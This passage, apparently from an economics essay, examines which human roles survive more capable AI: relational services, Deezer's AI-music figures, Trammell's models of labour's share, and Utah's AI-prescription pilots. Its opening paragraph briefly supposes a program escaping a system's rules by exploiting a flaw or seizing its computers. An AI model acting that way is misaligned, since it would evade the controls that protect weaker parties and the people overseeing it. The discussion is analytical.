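A weaker agent can be safer in a market than in an ecosystem because the market's rules protect it. Human societies enforce property rights mainly by punishing thieves afterwards, which deters only those the authorities can catch. Miller and Drexler thought a computer system could prevent theft by giving programs no way to reach each other's data or money. But a program that found a flaw in the system, or gained control of the system's computers, would no longer be bound by these rules.

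Trade in nature usually has no such authority to enforce it. The partner choice that Hammerstein and Noë describe can discourage cheating, but only if the cheated partner survives and can withhold something. A plant can send less sugar to an ungenerous fungus, but withholding sugar gives it no leverage over an animal that eats the whole plant.

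## Roles that call for a particular kind of agent

In some roles it matters who does the work, so a stronger agent can copy the skill and still not fill the role. Customers may prefer a human, as at a concert, or the law may require one, as it usually does for prescribing medicine. A role may also be tied to a particular person, as with a friend, an owner or a voter. By contrast, a company that needs a drawing checked does not usually care who or what checks it.

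These roles fall outside the hard case because the weaker agent has something the stronger one cannot produce. The value of this advantage depends on how long customers, lawmakers or friends continue to care about it.

### What people pay for human-made work

In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas expects many people to find work in a "relational sector", where the human's involvement is part of what the customer values. This sector includes teaching, nursing, therapy and hospitality as well as handmade goods. One of his examples is Starbucks, which automated much of its coffee-making, decided this had been a mistake and began hiring more baristas per store. The company also brought back ceramic cups and comfortable seats, so it is hard to tell how much the baristas mattered.

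Experiments can separate how much people value a product from how much they value who made it. Imas and Graelin Mandel asked people to bid for art prints and varied what the bidders were told about AI's part in making the work. A human-made print was worth 44% more when it was the only copy than when there were many. For AI-generated prints the difference was 21%, apparently because people felt that an AI system could always make another.

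These percentages measure the value of exclusivity, which is only part of any preference for human work. Suppose both kinds of print were worth $100 when there were many copies. A sole copy would then be worth $144 if it were human-made and $121 if it were AI-generated, a difference of 19%. This effect would add little or nothing for goods that come in many copies.

Customers also have to know who made what they are buying. In a 2025 survey for the music-streaming service Deezer, 97% of people failed a blind test with two AI-generated songs and one human one. If passing meant classifying all three songs correctly, about 88% would have failed by guessing at random, so listeners may have tended to mistake the AI songs for human ones.

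### AI-generated music on Deezer

Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, according to the company's October report, *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). On peak days these tracks make up more than half of all uploads, but they account for only 1–3% of streams. Their share of streams was the same in April, when Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) put their number at 75,000 a day.

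Human listening is probably even lower. Deezer found that up to 85% of the streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, typically played by bots so that someone could collect royalties. If the fraud rate is still that high, people listening to AI tracks account for less than half a percent of all streams.

These figures may not show a strong preference for human musicians, because Deezer labels AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, so listeners seldom come across them. The figures also compare new uploads with listening to the whole catalogue, and a new track by an unknown human would get few streams too. On Spotify, AI-generated bands have drawn millions of streams without telling listeners how they made the music, according to The Star's *AI-generated music now makes up 44% of new songs on Deezer* (2026).

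A second survey suggests that many people hear AI music without realising it. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 74% of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. Of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October, nearly 57% had at least one fully AI-generated track in their library. One track is a low threshold, and the two figures describe different groups of people. Deezer also sells its detection software, so it benefits from concern about the problem.

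In the same survey, 80% of people wanted labels on AI music, but only 41% of streaming users wanted to filter out fully AI-generated music. Even with labels, the other users' preference for human-made music may be too weak to protect musicians from cheaper AI rivals.

### Whether compute can outweigh the human touch

Restrepo's model assumes that enough compute can do any work. He considers the objection that patients will always want a human therapist, and asks the reader to imagine an AI system that matches the best therapists, knows the patient perfectly, never tires and is available at any hour. He doubts that many patients would still insist on a human, or that parents would keep a sick child from better treatment because it lacked "the human touch".

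The argument is persuasive for medicine, because patients mainly want to get well. It is less persuasive when customers want a particular person, such as a singer they bought a ticket to see, because extra compute cannot provide that person.

Imas argues that demand for such work will grow as AI makes people richer. The share of Americans working in farming fell from about 40% in 1900 to under 2% because people spent their rising incomes on things other than food, though they eat at least as much as before. The economists Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri estimate that rising incomes explain over 75% of such shifts between sectors, and that changing prices explain the rest. In 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, but the ratio was much larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education.

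Philip Trammell shows in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) that even a mild taste for human work could, in principle, keep labour's share of income high. He supposes that a person's satisfaction is

u = 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

K is the quantity of machine-made goods per person and L the quantity of human work. Machine-made goods can bring up to 10 units of satisfaction and human work at most 1. But the number of workers is limited, and each extra machine-made good is worth less than the last. If L stays at 1 and prices reflect what one more unit of each is worth to the buyer, spending changes as follows.

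| Machine-made goods per person (K) | Share of spending that goes to human work |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 99% |

Trammell nevertheless expects labour's share to fall towards zero. Other things may stay scarce too, such as natural resources, and inventors will keep finding new products to spend money on. Human service also takes up the customer's time. To include this, he changes the formula to

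u = (1 − L) × N(1 − e^−K) + L

where L is now the fraction of the customer's time spent with human providers and N is the quality of the machine-made alternatives. Once N(1 − e^−K) is greater than 1, an hour with a machine is worth more than an hour with a person, and the customer would turn down the human service even if it were free. Trammell thinks rich people who prefer driverless taxis already feel this way about human drivers.

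In a reply to Imas, he adds that the rich seem to have spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages. People are now hundreds of times richer, yet they spend almost none of their income on performers, presumably because there are so many new things to buy. Imas answers that the relational sector is much broader than entertainment, and that machine-made goods won in the past because most households could afford little else.

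Unlike the job of court musician, teaching and nursing have survived. But until recently no machine could do these jobs, so past spending on them doesn't show how much people were paying for the skill and how much for having a human do the work.

### When the law requires a human

A legal requirement protects a role even when customers would prefer the machine. In Utah, practising medicine ordinarily requires a state licence. But the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree with the relevant regulator to adjust a rule for one AI product for a limited, supervised period, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

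Under one such agreement, the company Doctronic began using AI in January 2026 to renew prescriptions for 190 common drugs. A human doctor still had to issue the first prescription, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). Nine months later, the state let an AI from another company, Nolla Health, issue first prescriptions. The company's app examines photographs of adults with mild to moderate acne and can prescribe a treatment, from $4.99 a month.

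ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes how the physicians' role shrinks in stages. The last column is based on an assumed three minutes per review.

| Stage | What physicians do | Reviews per 1,000 prescriptions | Physicians' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two physicians approve every prescription in advance | 2,000 | 100 hours |
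| Up to 500 patients | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 1,000 | 50 hours |
| After that | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month | 100 | 5 hours |

Physicians also review every case where the patient has a side effect or the app refers them onwards. To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement between the AI and the physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

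A doctor who instead saw 1,000 acne patients for 15 minutes each would need 250 hours. In the final stage, routine reviews would take that long only if the AI wrote 50,000 prescriptions. The role can therefore lose almost all its hours even though every stage still includes a physician. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, warned Utah in May that human review in such pilots becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

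The role left to humans may be mostly to take responsibility. In the later phases of the Doctronic pilot, the AI decides by itself. Drug Topics (2026) reports that the prescription still names one of the company's physicians, and that Doctronic accepts that it and its physicians are liable for any problems. One physician can be named on far more prescriptions than he or she could write.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) is more hopeful about this kind of work. In a reply to Restrepo, it argues that people will keep a comparative advantage in checking AI's work and accepting liability for it, because unchecked AI could do hidden damage to the economy. The Utah pilots are some evidence that people want such checks at first, but the regulator plans to accept far fewer of them once the AI has a good record.

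A profession may have little say over a role reserved for it. The head of Utah's medical licensing board told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he and his colleagues learned of the Doctronic pilot from the news. Eleven board members asked the state to halt it. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) answered that each agreement was a controlled test of safety, and the pilot continued. Board members did help develop the acne pilot, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

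The state official in charge told KSL that Utah has too few health workers, long waits and high prices. While the shortage lasts, doctors can move to other patients, and Nolla's medical adviser says that dermatologists' time is better spent on melanoma than on basic acne. A reserved role, like a wildlife reserve, depends on the continued support of those who could end it. It also becomes more expensive to keep as the AI alternative becomes cheaper.

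### When the role is to be a particular person

Roles such as voter, owner and friend are the safest from a more capable rival because holding them doesn't depend on a skill the rival could copy. An AI system might choose better candidates than a voter would, manage a house better than its owner or give better advice than a friend, but that would not give it any of those roles.

Roles that call for a particular kind of agent can still lose their importance. A voter who always follows an AI system's advice still has the vote but no longer makes the decision. If a government gave votes to AI systems, their owners could make enough copies to outnumber all other voters. An owner can sell property or have it stolen. Nobody can take over an old friendship, but a friend can spend more and more time with other people or AI systems instead.

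AI models can have a role of this kind too. Anthropic, for example, kept Claude Opus 3 available partly because subscribers were fond of it. But any copy of that model would serve equally well, so Anthropic can keep it in the role for as long as the company is willing to pay for the chips.

Most of these roles do not pay. Selling a vote is generally illegal, and someone who charges for friendship is selling a service and competes with other providers. Owning things does bring in income, and voters can support taxes and benefits that cover their living costs when wages do not.

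### How many people, and at what pay

Imas counts nearly 50 million American jobs in education, care, hospitality and similar services, or roughly three in ten. That is an optimistic estimate of how many would survive, since many customers might accept a machine. The narrower category of arts, entertainment and recreation makes up 1.1% of American GDP, according to Forethought, and its wages make up less than 0.6%.

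A small share of a very rich economy could still pay well. If people in general earn wages only from work that calls for a human, average pay is

pay = (share of income that goes to human workers × income per person) ÷ fraction of people who work

The table supposes that half of all people work.

| Income per person | Share that goes to human workers | Average pay |
|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 50% | $80,000 |
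| $80,000 | 1% | $1,600 |
| $800,000 | 1% | $16,000 |
| $8 million | 1% | $160,000 |

Whether $16,000 would be enough to live on depends on the price of food and land by then. Incomes could also vary widely around that average. A record 159 million people attended shows by the concert company Live Nation in 2025 (Fortune, 2026), but a single band can fill a stadium. Trammell notes that a few top entertainers might earn most of the income that goes to labour while typical wages shrink to a tiny fraction of GDP. Nursing and teaching would spread income among more people, because each nurse or teacher can look after only so many patients or pupils.

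Licences raise pay partly by limiting who may do the work, so licensed occupations cannot also provide jobs for everyone AI has displaced. If those people all turn to work that needs no licence, such as waiting at tables, they will push down pay for that work.

Much also depends on where the customers live. Imas warns that the argument works best for rich countries, whose residents could afford to pay for human service. Many poorer countries have built their economies on making goods for export, which AI may learn to make more cheaply, and workers there cannot provide in-person services, such as waiting tables, to customers in rich countries.
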